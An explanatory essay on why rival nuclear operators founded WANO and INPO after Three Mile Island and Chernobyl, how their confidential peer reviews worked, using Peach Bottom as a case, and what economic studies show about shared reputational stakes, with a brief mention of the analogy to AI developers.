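# The World Association of Nuclear Operators: why rival operators founded it, how its confidential peer review works, and whether AI developers share a similar stake

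## What it means for competing firms to share a safety stake

The companies and state organisations that run nuclear power plants use the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to inspect one another's plants and exchange reports of mishaps. Nearly all of them, in the West and in the Soviet bloc, founded it in Moscow in May 1989, three years after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Its inspectors are engineers and managers on loan from other operators. Their reports go to the operator they visited and are not made public.

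What brought the founders together was a belief about business as much as about safety: an accident at any one plant, they held, costs everyone who runs a reactor. Economists and management scholars have looked at the same belief in chemicals, air travel, car-making and banking, and have found it partly right. Lately the argument has reached artificial intelligence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts the harm that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the reputation of every leading AI developer among that industry's unsolved problems. (Three Mile Island was the American reactor accident of 1979.)

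### Operators, regulators and the IAEA

An operator is the company or state body that runs a nuclear power plant. In the West in the 1980s, it was usually an electricity utility that also ran coal or oil stations. Shareholders owned most of the American utilities, though the federal government's Tennessee Valley Authority also ran reactors. Private regional companies such as Tokyo Electric Power ran most of Japan's reactors, while the state-owned Électricité de France owned nearly every reactor in France. In the Soviet Union, government ministries ran the plants directly. The Ministry of Power and Electrification ran Chernobyl, and the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons ran the plant outside Leningrad. A ministry had no share price and its customers could not switch to another supplier, but like an American utility, it could lose its building programme.

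A regulator is the government authority that licenses and inspects plants and can shut them down, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. It earns nothing from the electricity. Its powers also stop at the border, so no Western regulator in 1986 could do anything about a badly run reactor in the Soviet Union.

The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are states, whereas WANO's members are the plant operators themselves. The IAEA has sent teams to review the running of plants since 1982. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an industry account, those teams go where a government has asked for them and include staff from regulators. WANO's teams come from operators. The IAEA also lacks a regulator's powers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which its secretariat helped to draft and which came into force in 1996,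 relies on the common interest of the states that signed it and provides no sanctions.

### How one firm's accident reaches the others

The shared stake is the loss that an accident at one firm causes to the rest of its industry. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after Three Mile Island, said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the chemical industry, quotes him and treats the hostage problem as a relative of overfishing, in which each fisherman gains by taking more than the shared stock can bear. Nuclear utilities share a reputation rather than a physical stock. Barnett and King, with Michael Lenox, had named this the "reputation commons" in 2002. It exists only when one firm's conduct affects what people think of another.

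Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give several reasons why outsiders judge an industry's firms together. The firms use much the same equipment and methods, so a failure at one is some evidence about the rest. Outsiders also lack the expertise to tell good firms from bad, or would have to spend too much to acquire it, and they remember disasters out of proportion to their number. Barnett and King add a bureaucratic reason. When American officials could not establish who had filled the country's toxic dumps, the government charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up, however careful it had been. Nuclear power looks like a strong case on all these counts. Few people who live near a reactor could say how its operator compares with one in the next state, let alone one in another country.

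The loss is not guaranteed, though, because customers who leave one firm may go to its rivals. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) distinguishes two effects of a bankruptcy on the firm's competitors. The contagion effect, applied to accidents, is the loss to other firms when the public, customers or governments judge the whole industry by the firm that failed. The competitive effect is the gain to other firms from customers who leave it. On average, a bankruptcy reduced competitors' value by 1 per cent, but in industries with few firms and little debt their value rose. *Consumer Response to Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* examines car sales after Chrysler's bankruptcy, when buyers could either switch to another maker or begin to doubt that the other makers would survive, and reports a net loss of demand for the rivals.

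Air travel is closer to nuclear power because the trigger is an accident. *The competitive impact of air crashes* (1998) measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. Passengers switching airlines should help the rivals with the most overlap, while a general fear of flying should hurt all of them alike. Share prices showed both effects. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the death toll. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares rose after crashes that killed few people and fell after large disasters.

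Households in the 1980s generally bought power from their local utility, so a nuclear operator had little to gain when a neighbouring one lost public trust. People who turned against reactors turned to coal or gas, or to politicians who promised to close the reactors. The competitive effect between operators should therefore be small and the contagion effect large, which can be checked against the years after Chernobyl.

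### Ten operators and one precaution

A large shared stake may still not change how anyone runs a plant. A simple calculation shows why, using invented numbers that are far tidier than real ones would be.

Suppose ten operators each run one plant, and each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. An accident costs the plant's operator $5 billion and each of the other nine $2 billion, through cancelled orders, stricter rules and public hostility. Each operator's expected loss from its own plant is then $5 million a year. Its expected loss from each of the other plants is $2 million a year, or $18 million for all nine. More than three-quarters of its total expected loss therefore comes from plants it does not run.

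Suppose a precaution, such as better training for control-room crews, halves a plant's risk and costs 6 million a year. Cutting the risk by 1 in 2,000 is worth 2.5 million a year to the operator that pays for it and 1 million to each of the other nine. The industry therefore saves 11.5 million a year by spending 6 million, but the operator that pays loses 3.5 million.

If all ten operators take the precaution, each pays 6 million, saves 2.5 million at its own plant and saves 9 million from the other nine's precautions, for a net gain of 5.5 million. An operator that skips the precaution while the other nine take it pays nothing and still saves 9 million. The table gives one operator's yearly gain or loss, in millions, compared with nobody taking the precaution.

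| | The other nine take it | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| This operator takes it | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| This operator does not | +9 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the operator is 3.5 million better off without the precaution. Benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for one's own is called free riding. If all ten operators reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of 5.5 million. So a shared stake gives every operator a reason to watch the others, but it isn't enough to make any of them take the precaution. A penalty worth more than 3.5 million a year reverses the choice in both columns.

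If inspectors notice a missing precaution only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 7 million to have the same force. Somebody also has to impose it, and bringing one careless neighbour into line is worth only 1 million a year to any single operator. If an operator would lose more than that in money or goodwill by confronting the neighbour, it will prefer to leave the job to somebody else. An operator that owned five of the ten plants would save 2.5 million at the plant where it took the precaution and 1 million at each of its other four, a total of 6.5 million, so it would pay the 6 million without the threat of a penalty. Big operators therefore have more reason than small ones to lead such a scheme.

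Limited assets, however, weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions, because it cannot lose more than it has. Trout's paper discusses at length firms whose assets could not cover the harm they might do. If the operator in the example were worth only 3 billion, the precaution would save it 1.5 million a year instead of 2.5 million, and the penalty would have to exceed 4.5 million.

Plants also differ in risk, and this may matter more than anything else in the calculation. If one of the ten has a risk of 1 in 100 and the rest are unchanged, that plant costs each of the other operators an expected 20 million a year, more than the remaining eight plants cost that operator combined. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014), a study of European chlorine companies trying to restore their reputation after critics had accused them of being unsafe, treats an industry's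 good name roughly this way, as something its weakest member can spoil for everyone. But the operator of the bad plant would save itself 25 million a year by spending 6 million, so it has reason to act without a penalty. If it has not acted, the most likely explanation is that its managers do not know how bad their plant is, and a visit from experienced colleagues could then do more good than a fine.

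### Chemical firms and New York banks

Chemical makers have tried something like the ten operators' scheme. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In 1989 the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, and from 1990 it made participation a condition of membership. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved over the five days after each. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the drop was about 1.1 per cent, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least certain, because only about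 4 per cent of the observations come from those years.

So the shared stake grew after a disaster and shrank after the firms organised. But firms that stayed out of Responsible Care got as much protection as firms that joined, as the theory of free riding would predict. It is also doubtful that the programme worked by making firms cleaner, because earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other firms did. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, a working paper by Lenox (2003), reports that dirtier firms were on the whole more likely to join, and that for its first decade the programme let members monitor themselves and had no history of expelling anyone. Barnett and King think the programme worked by providing information, through plant tours, outreach to local officials and a quick joint response when something went wrong.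 A firm might reduce accidents without reducing pollution, but the share prices are not evidence that plants became safer.

An industry body that is good at calming the public can weaken its members' own reason for preventing accidents. In the invented example, if good publicity cut each bystander's loss from 2 billion to half a billion, the precaution would be worth only 4.75 million a year to the whole industry. That is less than it costs, so ten sensible operators would agree to do without it.

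Yue and Ingram are more hopeful about self-regulation because the New York Clearing House Association, a group of commercial banks, kept its members prudent and so limited the spread of lost confidence during bank panics. The association could inspect, punish and expel its members. Nuclear operators can copy the inspections, but expulsion is a much weaker threat among them, because an expelled operator keeps running its reactor and the others still stand to lose 2 billion each if it fails. As Lenox points out, American antitrust rules also forbid competitors to jointly boycott another competitor, so a voluntary body can impose only the penalties its members will accept, and a member can escape even those by leaving.

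The 5 billion and the 2 billion count only losses to firms. People who lose their homes, farmland or health count only so far as they can sue, vote or get a regulator to act. Suppose an accident would cost them a further 50 billion, another invented figure. The precaution would then be worth 25 million a year to them, on top of the 11.5 million it is worth to the industry, so the country would gain from it even at a price of 20 million. The ten operators would turn it down at that price, however thorough their inspections and however stiff their penalties, because it would cost them more than it saved them. Only someone who counts the public's 25 million has a reason to insist on it, which in practice means a regulator, a legislature or a court.

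## 1979 to 1988: Three Mile Island and the American operators' own inspectorate

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power, exactly a year after its first chain reaction (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). It shut itself down as it should have, but a relief valve on the cooling system stuck open and let water drain out. The control-room crew misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expected the cleanup to cost more than a billion dollars. The Academies blamed awkward machinery, badly trained crews and a style of regulation that had lulled managers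 into neglecting their own responsibilities.

Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, where a relief valve stuck open and the crew cut back the cooling water. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. In *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, Blandford and May (2012) found that similar warnings had preceded all three major reactor accidents, often at another company's plant or in another country.

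President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It asked the industry to set safety standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, and to have somebody independent check that plants met them. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to do this work, according to INPO's *Our History*. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million a year, according to *Learning by Accident?*, a study of the industry's safety record by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996).

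The utilities had a good deal to protect. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a later head of INPO, counted 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978, of which 97 were canceled, with billions of dollars lost. The accident did not cause all of the cancellations, since slower growth in electricity demand was already leading to them before 1979. But a utility with a half-built reactor needed the public and the licensing authorities to keep tolerating reactors in general.

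Joseph Rees bases his account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, on the view that after Three Mile Island each company's licence to operate depended on the conduct of the weakest. He calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation". The utilities came to share a view of what a well-run plant looks like, a kind of industrial morality, and those that fell short had to answer to their peers.

### How INPO judged a plant

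INPO's evaluations started from written performance objectives, which described good practice in broad terms. Notes from a December 1985 evaluation of the Peach Bottom plant show how INPO's evaluators used them. One objective was that managers and supervisors should watch and assess the station's work to improve it. The evaluators spent their visit observing that work and found managers too little involved in day-to-day coaching. They recommended that managers observe operations and maintenance more often, and noted that the previous year's team had made a related finding. Two members of the visiting team who judged the control room were "peer evaluators".

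The team then presented its findings to the company's top executives at an exit meeting, and INPO gave the plant an overall score. In the 1980s the worst score was 5, which INPO labelled "marginal". A company whose plant scored poorly could expect a follow-up visit within months and an early return of the full team.

INPO did not publish the scores, but it showed them to the chief executives of the other companies. Slides on its method, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describe a board of chief executives and senior managers and an annual conference that every member attends. A chief executive whose plant had scored badly therefore had to face a room of peers who knew. In the example of the ten operators, no single company gained enough from correcting a careless neighbour to make the effort worthwhile. Companies can avoid that problem by jointly paying a staff to confront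 the careless operator, though embarrassment is a penalty of uncertain size and works only on people who care what the others think.

Insurance added some financial pressure to the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so a large claim from one falls on the rest. Insurance usually weakens the policyholder's reason to take care, and Trout lists ways insurers counter this, including monitoring policyholders and making cover conditional on agreed practices. NEIL could use INPO for both. As a condition of insurance, it required each company to have INPO send NEIL the evaluation reports on the company's plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government's inspectors, claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He also thinks the utilities founded INPO because they realised that federal liability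 law had made them one another's insurers, since all would have to contribute if one plant's accident did enough damage.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in southern Pennsylvania. Much of what outsiders know about the plant's troubles comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), passed it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. Pate had an obvious interest in showing that INPO had given good warning, but Austin did not dispute his chronology and accepted that senior management had responded inadequately.

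In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive about them at the exit meeting. They thought managers at the plant were unwilling to confront bad work and suspected that head office would undermine them if they did. The next team came early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a score of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were unacceptably low. He wrote again because the managers had been so defensive at the exit meeting, and met Everett privately in April 1986 after a mishap with the reactor's control rods. That autumn the evaluators found some improvement, and the score improved to 4.

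The regulator had reached much the same view. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of errors by licensed control-room staff, whose attitude it called complacent. The NRC's senior official wrote to Everett, and its chairman met him in November.

Late in 1986 the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the crews more professional. The crews resented them. The engineers told management what they were seeing, and when that had no effect they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because control-room staff were sleeping on duty. INPO had been complaining about the supervision of those crews for two years, but Pate did not claim that his teams had caught anyone asleep. The company's own interviews, which it let INPO read only after a long argument, described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room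 and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

After January 1985, Philadelphia Electric's executives had a written diagnosis from their peers, and they treated it as an irritation. Ignorance might explain why some managers run a bad plant when a safer one would save them money, but it can't explain why these executives did.

Pate's chronology shows no approach to the directors before August 1987, five months after the shutdown, when a board committee asked him to brief it. He told the committee that the NRC might well approve the company's recovery plan, but that head office had not changed and the improvements were unlikely to last. The executives kept telling the NRC that the fault lay mainly with the plant, which the commissioners did not accept. In September INPO scored Peach Bottom 5 again. When a team presented its criticisms of head office in October, the chief executive asked,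 in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

The January 1988 letter went to the board's committee, with a copy for every director. Pate called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and attributed it to the company's leadership. He pointed out that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

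Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by TMIA, a citizens' group that watches the Three Mile Island plant. The next day the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) used INPO's findings to demand formal public hearings. By 21 April the company had a new chief executive, who told the regional office of the NRC (1988) that the shutdown order had been necessary. The NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), later promised in writing that the plant would not restart until the Commission was satisfied that the public was adequately protected.

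INPO can take some credit for the change at the top, since the executives had kept their jobs through ten months of shutdown and Austin was gone within a month of the letter. It is harder to say how much of this was due to peer pressure. The shutdown had by then cost the company a reported $58 million, nearly three hundred times the 1986 fine. Two years of private criticism from INPO and the NRC had achieved little. Pate could tell the directors whom to blame, but he had no power to close the plant, and they might have been much slower to listen if it had still been earning money.

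### Did the plants become safer?

David and his colleagues measured how the risk of unplanned shutdowns changed across the industry after 1979. They took the 47 American reactors of any size that were in commercial operation before 1976 and followed each one until 1991. Most of the unplanned shutdowns began with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram at high power puts heavy stress on the equipment and tests safety systems that might fail, so fewer scrams should mean fewer chances of a serious accident.

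A simple count would mislead, because a plant that is shut for repairs cannot have an unplanned outage. The study therefore looked at 5,349 separate runs of operation, each lasting from one shutdown to the next, and estimated the risk on day *t* of a run as

risk(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(α + *x*β).

Here λ₀(*t*) is a curve common to all plants, which allows the risk to change during a run. The term *x*β adjusts for the time since the plant last refuelled, the length of its previous outage and whether it was in its first year. The remaining term, α, takes a separate value for each plant in each of the periods 1976 to 1979, 1980 to 1985 and 1986 to 1991. Comparing two periods cancels out the common curve, so the change in α gives the change in risk.

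Average risk in the middle period was 80 per cent of its level before the reforms, and in the last period 51 per cent, with a margin of error from 46 to 56 per cent. It fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none. It fell significantly at twelve of the fifteen reactors that had started with the highest risk, but at only three of the fifteen that had started with the lowest. Risk at Peach Bottom's two reactors fell by about 25 and 14 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

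Some of the improvement at the worst plants might be chance, since an exceptionally bad record tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing has changed. But that can't explain why the average for all 47 plants halved. The crews' growing experience doesn't fit the timing either, because gains from experience normally come fastest in a plant's early years, and here the improvement sped up as the reactors entered their second decade. Meanwhile, the industry had spent heavily on training. Its training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and it went from 12 full-scale control-room simulators to 71 by 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by only two-thirds.

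It is harder to say who deserves the credit. Every utility joined INPO at about the time that the NRC brought in its own programme of better control rooms, more training and closer inspection. No American operators stayed outside INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. David and colleagues refer to "NRC-led" efforts in their study's abstract. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of federal safety regulation. It adds that state and local commissions also became more willing to disallow utilities' operating costs. Both changes put pressure on the companies from outside INPO. Some of the improvement may have paid for itself. At the 27 reactors with significant falls, unplanned outages took up 125 fewer days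 of operation a year in total, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity.

Unplanned outages are also an imperfect guide to danger. Before the accident, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47, although it had the same valve flaw as its twin. INPO's members have had at least one bad scare since. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) used the plant as an example of how problems creep in when managers pay too little attention to safety.

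### The regulator behind the inspectorate

Rees later argued, with Neil Gunningham, that a regime like INPO's needs a standing threat of government regulation. The events at Peach Bottom fit that argument well, as do those after Three Mile Island. The National Academies note that the NRC was considering stricter regulation in the early 1980s, just as the utilities were building up their own organisations. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), an audit for Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over its members and that the industry had never meant it to replace the NRC.

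There is a reasonable argument against detailed federal regulation. *Is self-regulation possible?* (1982) blames increasingly detailed federal rules for shifting responsibility for safety from the utility to the regulator, much as the National Academies did in explaining the accident. Pate similarly complained that managers at Philadelphia Electric kept adding layers of independent monitors because they thought the NRC wanted them, which weakened the supervisors who were supposed to be in charge. But a regulator can write fewer rules and still keep the power to close a plant. The closure is what mattered at Peach Bottom, and Pate did not object to it.

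A strong regulator also makes up for some of INPO's secrecy. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the campaign group Public Citizen had compared INPO's confidential reports with the NRC's public ones and found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. Tom Walsh, who campaigned to close a reactor in New York State, complained to the authorities that an industry group had become the watchdog and was eliminating public scrutiny guaranteed by law. But GAO's auditors found that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations, and they found no evidence that it relied on them instead of doing its own inspections.

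When the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, its co-chairman set the same condition. Claims Journal (2010) reported that he said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

That condition is now less secure in the industry that INPO was built for. *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC is cutting its safety inspections significantly under a 2025 presidential order. Participants in a February discussion, summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), suggested that INPO might speak up publicly for a strong and independent regulator. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, seems content to lean on INPO, whose process he described to E&E News as "way more intrusive than anything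 the NRC does". Every utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several start-ups hoping to build new kinds of reactor are balking at joining. They may have ordinary reasons, such as the cost, but if Gunningham and Rees are right, a weaker NRC will also make it easier for them to stay out.

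## 1986 to 1989: what Chernobyl cost operators in other countries

Early on 26 April 1986, engineers at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine running down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The reactor surged out of control and exploded, and the wind carried fallout over much of Europe. No operator outside the Soviet Union ran a reactor of that design. Yet many operators in other countries lost money, orders and public consent, and faced stricter regulators, as one would expect if an accident anywhere threatens nuclear power everywhere. How much of this was due to Chernobyl is uncertain, because nuclear power was already in trouble in several of those countries.

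### The fall in American share prices

Share prices react within days, so a slow trend such as weaker demand for electricity can't explain a sudden drop in them. Economists use a method called an event study to measure such drops. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, applied the standard equation to American electric utilities:

return(*t*) = α + β × market(*t*) + γ × D(*t*) + error

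The return is the change in a company's share price on day *t*, and β measures how closely the shares normally follow the stock market. D is 1 on days when the news was breaking and 0 on all others, so γ is the daily change on those days that the market's movement does not explain. A γ of −0.7 per cent over three days means a loss of about 2.1 per cent. Correcting for the market matters here because the S&P 500 fell by 2.8 per cent in the week of the news.

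Several teams had already used event studies on Three Mile Island. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) followed 83 utilities in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*. By Aktar's summary, the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4 per cent five weeks after the accident. The loss was 6.6 per cent for companies with at least a fifth of their capacity in reactors, and 6.9 per cent for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor.

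According to *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, adding up daily residuals, as Bowen and colleagues did, can mislead. But Hill and Schneeweis, who used monthly prices for 64 utilities, also found significant losses among the 34 with nuclear interests and none among the other 30. In *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) describe a study of the bond market, which found that lenders demanded a higher premium from every electric utility after Three Mile Island, with a larger increase for those that had reactors.

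American utility shares fell again after Chernobyl, even though the accident was on another continent. Fields and Janjigian (1989), in *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, found significant losses over the following twenty days, larger for companies that used nuclear power. Unlike Bowen and colleagues, they found that the shares had not become riskier. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) studied 71 utilities on the New York Stock Exchange and found that shares fell in every group. The largest losses were at companies with some nuclear capacity but less than 20 per cent, rather than at those with the most.

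Aktar studied a larger sample of 99 utilities over the three trading days from Monday 28 April and sorted them into finer groups. Some groups overlap because a company with working reactors could also be building another or be in dispute with its regulators.

| Utilities | Number | Change in share price, allowing for the market |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | 37 | −0.24% (could be chance) |
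| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.59% |
| 20 to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.91% |
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.64% |
| Building a reactor | 27 | −4.50% |
| In trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.59% |
| All | 99 | −2.12% |

Investors punished unfinished reactors more than working ones, which probably explains the strange 1993 result. United Illuminating, a Connecticut company, got only 8 per cent of its power from reactors, but its shares were among the two hardest hit. It owned part of the unfinished Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

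Aktar also estimated that a company lost about 0.4 per cent of its value for every ten percentage points of nuclear capacity, another 2 per cent if it had a reactor under construction, and another 2.4 per cent if it was already in trouble with the regulator. A company with 40 per cent nuclear capacity, a reactor under construction and regulatory trouble could therefore expect to lose about 6 per cent.

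The total loss came to $7.26 billion, or some $73 million per company. That is a large loss from an accident in Ukraine, but far less than the $2 billion that each bystander lost in the invented example of the ten operators. The estimate also covers only three days. After Three Mile Island, the average loss was about 1 per cent over the first four days in Aktar's figures, while Bowen and colleagues found a loss of 4 per cent after five weeks.

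Utilities without reactors did not benefit from the troubles of nuclear utilities, as they would have if the competitive effect had held. Other industries gained instead. Value Line, an investment service, reported that shares in heavy-oil companies rose as investors looked for substitutes for nuclear fuel.

But American investors have not reacted like this to every foreign accident. Ferstl and colleagues found that shares in Japanese, French and German nuclear utilities fell after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, but could not confirm any effect on American ones. They suggest that investors in the first three countries expected their governments to change policy. If they are right, an accident abroad lowers an operator's share price mainly when investors expect its own government to respond.

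### Seabrook and the American regulators

Aktar found that companies with plants near large populations lost more than others after Three Mile Island but not after Chernobyl, though the evidence for the Three Mile Island effect is fairly weak. Aktar infers that after Chernobyl investors expected any new regulation to affect all plants equally, perhaps because regulators were already driving nuclear power out of business.

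Chernobyl hurt the Seabrook nuclear plant through a state government's response. Americans were already arguing over whether to shrink the evacuation zone around reactors from ten miles to five when the accident happened. It strengthened opponents of the change, and the zone stayed at ten miles. Seabrook is close to the Massachusetts border, so its evacuation plan needed that state's help. In September 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis refused to provide it, citing Chernobyl. The reactor was ready, but it did not get a full-power licence until 1990.

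Public Service Company of New Hampshire, Seabrook's largest owner, had put more than $1.3 billion into the reactor. The company's shares fell 7.5 per cent in the days after Chernobyl, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. Chernobyl was not the only cause of the bankruptcy. Problems with the evacuation plan were already delaying Seabrook before the accident, and the company also stood to lose $300 million on a second reactor there.

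Congress also made American operators more dependent on one another by raising the liability they carry jointly for a nuclear accident. Aktar reports that it rose from $665 million before Chernobyl to $7 billion after it. But the liability act was due for renewal in 1987, so Congress would have had to revisit the figure even without Chernobyl.

### Polls, referendums and abandoned plants

Little systematic polling survives from the period. The best figures come from Finland, where the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 per cent immediately after the accident, and the share with a negative opinion rose from 32 to 44 per cent. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) quotes these figures from the OECD.

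American support for new nuclear plants had already fallen before Chernobyl. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power* gives CBS News figures for the share of Americans who favoured building them: 69 per cent in 1977, 46 per cent after Three Mile Island, and 34 per cent after Chernobyl. If these polls are comparable, support fell about twice as much after the smaller American accident as after the much larger Soviet one. Still, an ABC News survey after Chernobyl found that 58 per cent of respondents had become more fearful of a similar accident in the United States.

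Italy reacted most strongly. In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power, and majorities sided against the industry on all of them. The questions covered matters such as payments to towns that accepted a power station and the government's power to choose sites, and none directly addressed closing the plants. The government nevertheless took the result as a verdict on the whole programme and halted it. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* describes the referendum as spurred by Chernobyl.

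Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, counts the closure of all four Italian plants as a result of the vote, but the one at Garigliano had already closed in 1982. The state utility, ENEL, also lost a large plant it was building at Montalto di Castro. Italy burned oil for much of its electricity, and oil had just become cheap, which must have made the decision easier.

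Finland gave up its plans for another reactor and did not start building one until 2005. The Netherlands shelved plans for at least two. Switzerland abandoned a plant at Kaiseraugst in 1988, but protesters had been fighting that project since the mid-1970s.

Sweden's operators lost much less than the political pressure on them might suggest. After a referendum that followed Three Mile Island, Sweden had decided to close its reactors by 2010. Chernobyl brought heavy pressure to close them sooner. In 1988 parliament set dates in the mid-1990s for closing the first two, but it dropped those dates in 1991. About two-thirds of the country's plants were still operating at the end of 2010. Csereklyei cites research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who thinks politicians' short-term interests explain Swedish nuclear policy better than any change in their beliefs.

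Some governments kept building reactors. Japan began building two more at Ohi, in 1987 and 1988, and France began one at Civaux in 1988 and another in 1991. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government approved a new reactor at Sizewell in March 1987, less than a year after the accident, because it wanted to depend less on coal miners. In November 1989 the government put off the next three reactors, because preparations for selling the electricity industry had exposed how much nuclear power cost.

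Where governments did turn against reactors, fossil-fuel interests may have helped persuade them. Makarin and colleagues matched about 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014 with donations from fossil-fuel companies. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, particularly on close votes, but not before it.

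In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, though they raised other public-safety issues no more often than their colleagues. The American evidence is not proof, because donors may have given to politicians who were already changing their minds. But the pattern is plausible, since coal companies and miners gained when reactors lost support, as heavy-oil companies did on the stock market.

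### The Soviet ministries

The Soviet government at first continued its nuclear programme, and had Chernobyl's three surviving reactors running again by the end of 1987. But public opposition grew as Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship. In January 1988 the authorities abandoned a plant in the early stages of construction near Krasnodar, in southern Russia, after local protests. That September thousands of Lithuanians joined hands around the Ignalina plant, which had reactors of the Chernobyl type, and the government gave up work on a third reactor there. Armenia's two reactors closed early in 1989, after a severe earthquake the previous December added to long-standing objections to them.

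On 20 April 1989, less than a month before WANO's founding, the news agency Tass announced that the Council of Ministers had abandoned the fifth and sixth reactors at Chernobyl, where work had stopped after the accident. The government would also plan no further expansion of other stations with reactors of that type, such as those at Kursk and Smolensk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cancel Plans for 2 New Reactors at Chernobyl* (1989), which carried the announcement, gave the official size of the Soviet programme as 45 reactors in operation and another 34 plants under construction, so the ministries kept most of their programme.

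Operators of the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors also had to pay for changes to them. Engineers added material to absorb neutrons and installed faster shutdown systems. The extra absorbers meant that operators had to use more highly enriched fuel. According to Tass, the government would also rebuild its working reactors from the 1970s between 1989 and 1994. Stations had to make these changes even though their crews had done nothing wrong, including the station outside Leningrad, which another ministry had run. Stations with the same kind of reactor most obviously shared a stake in each other's safety, as owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors had in 1979.

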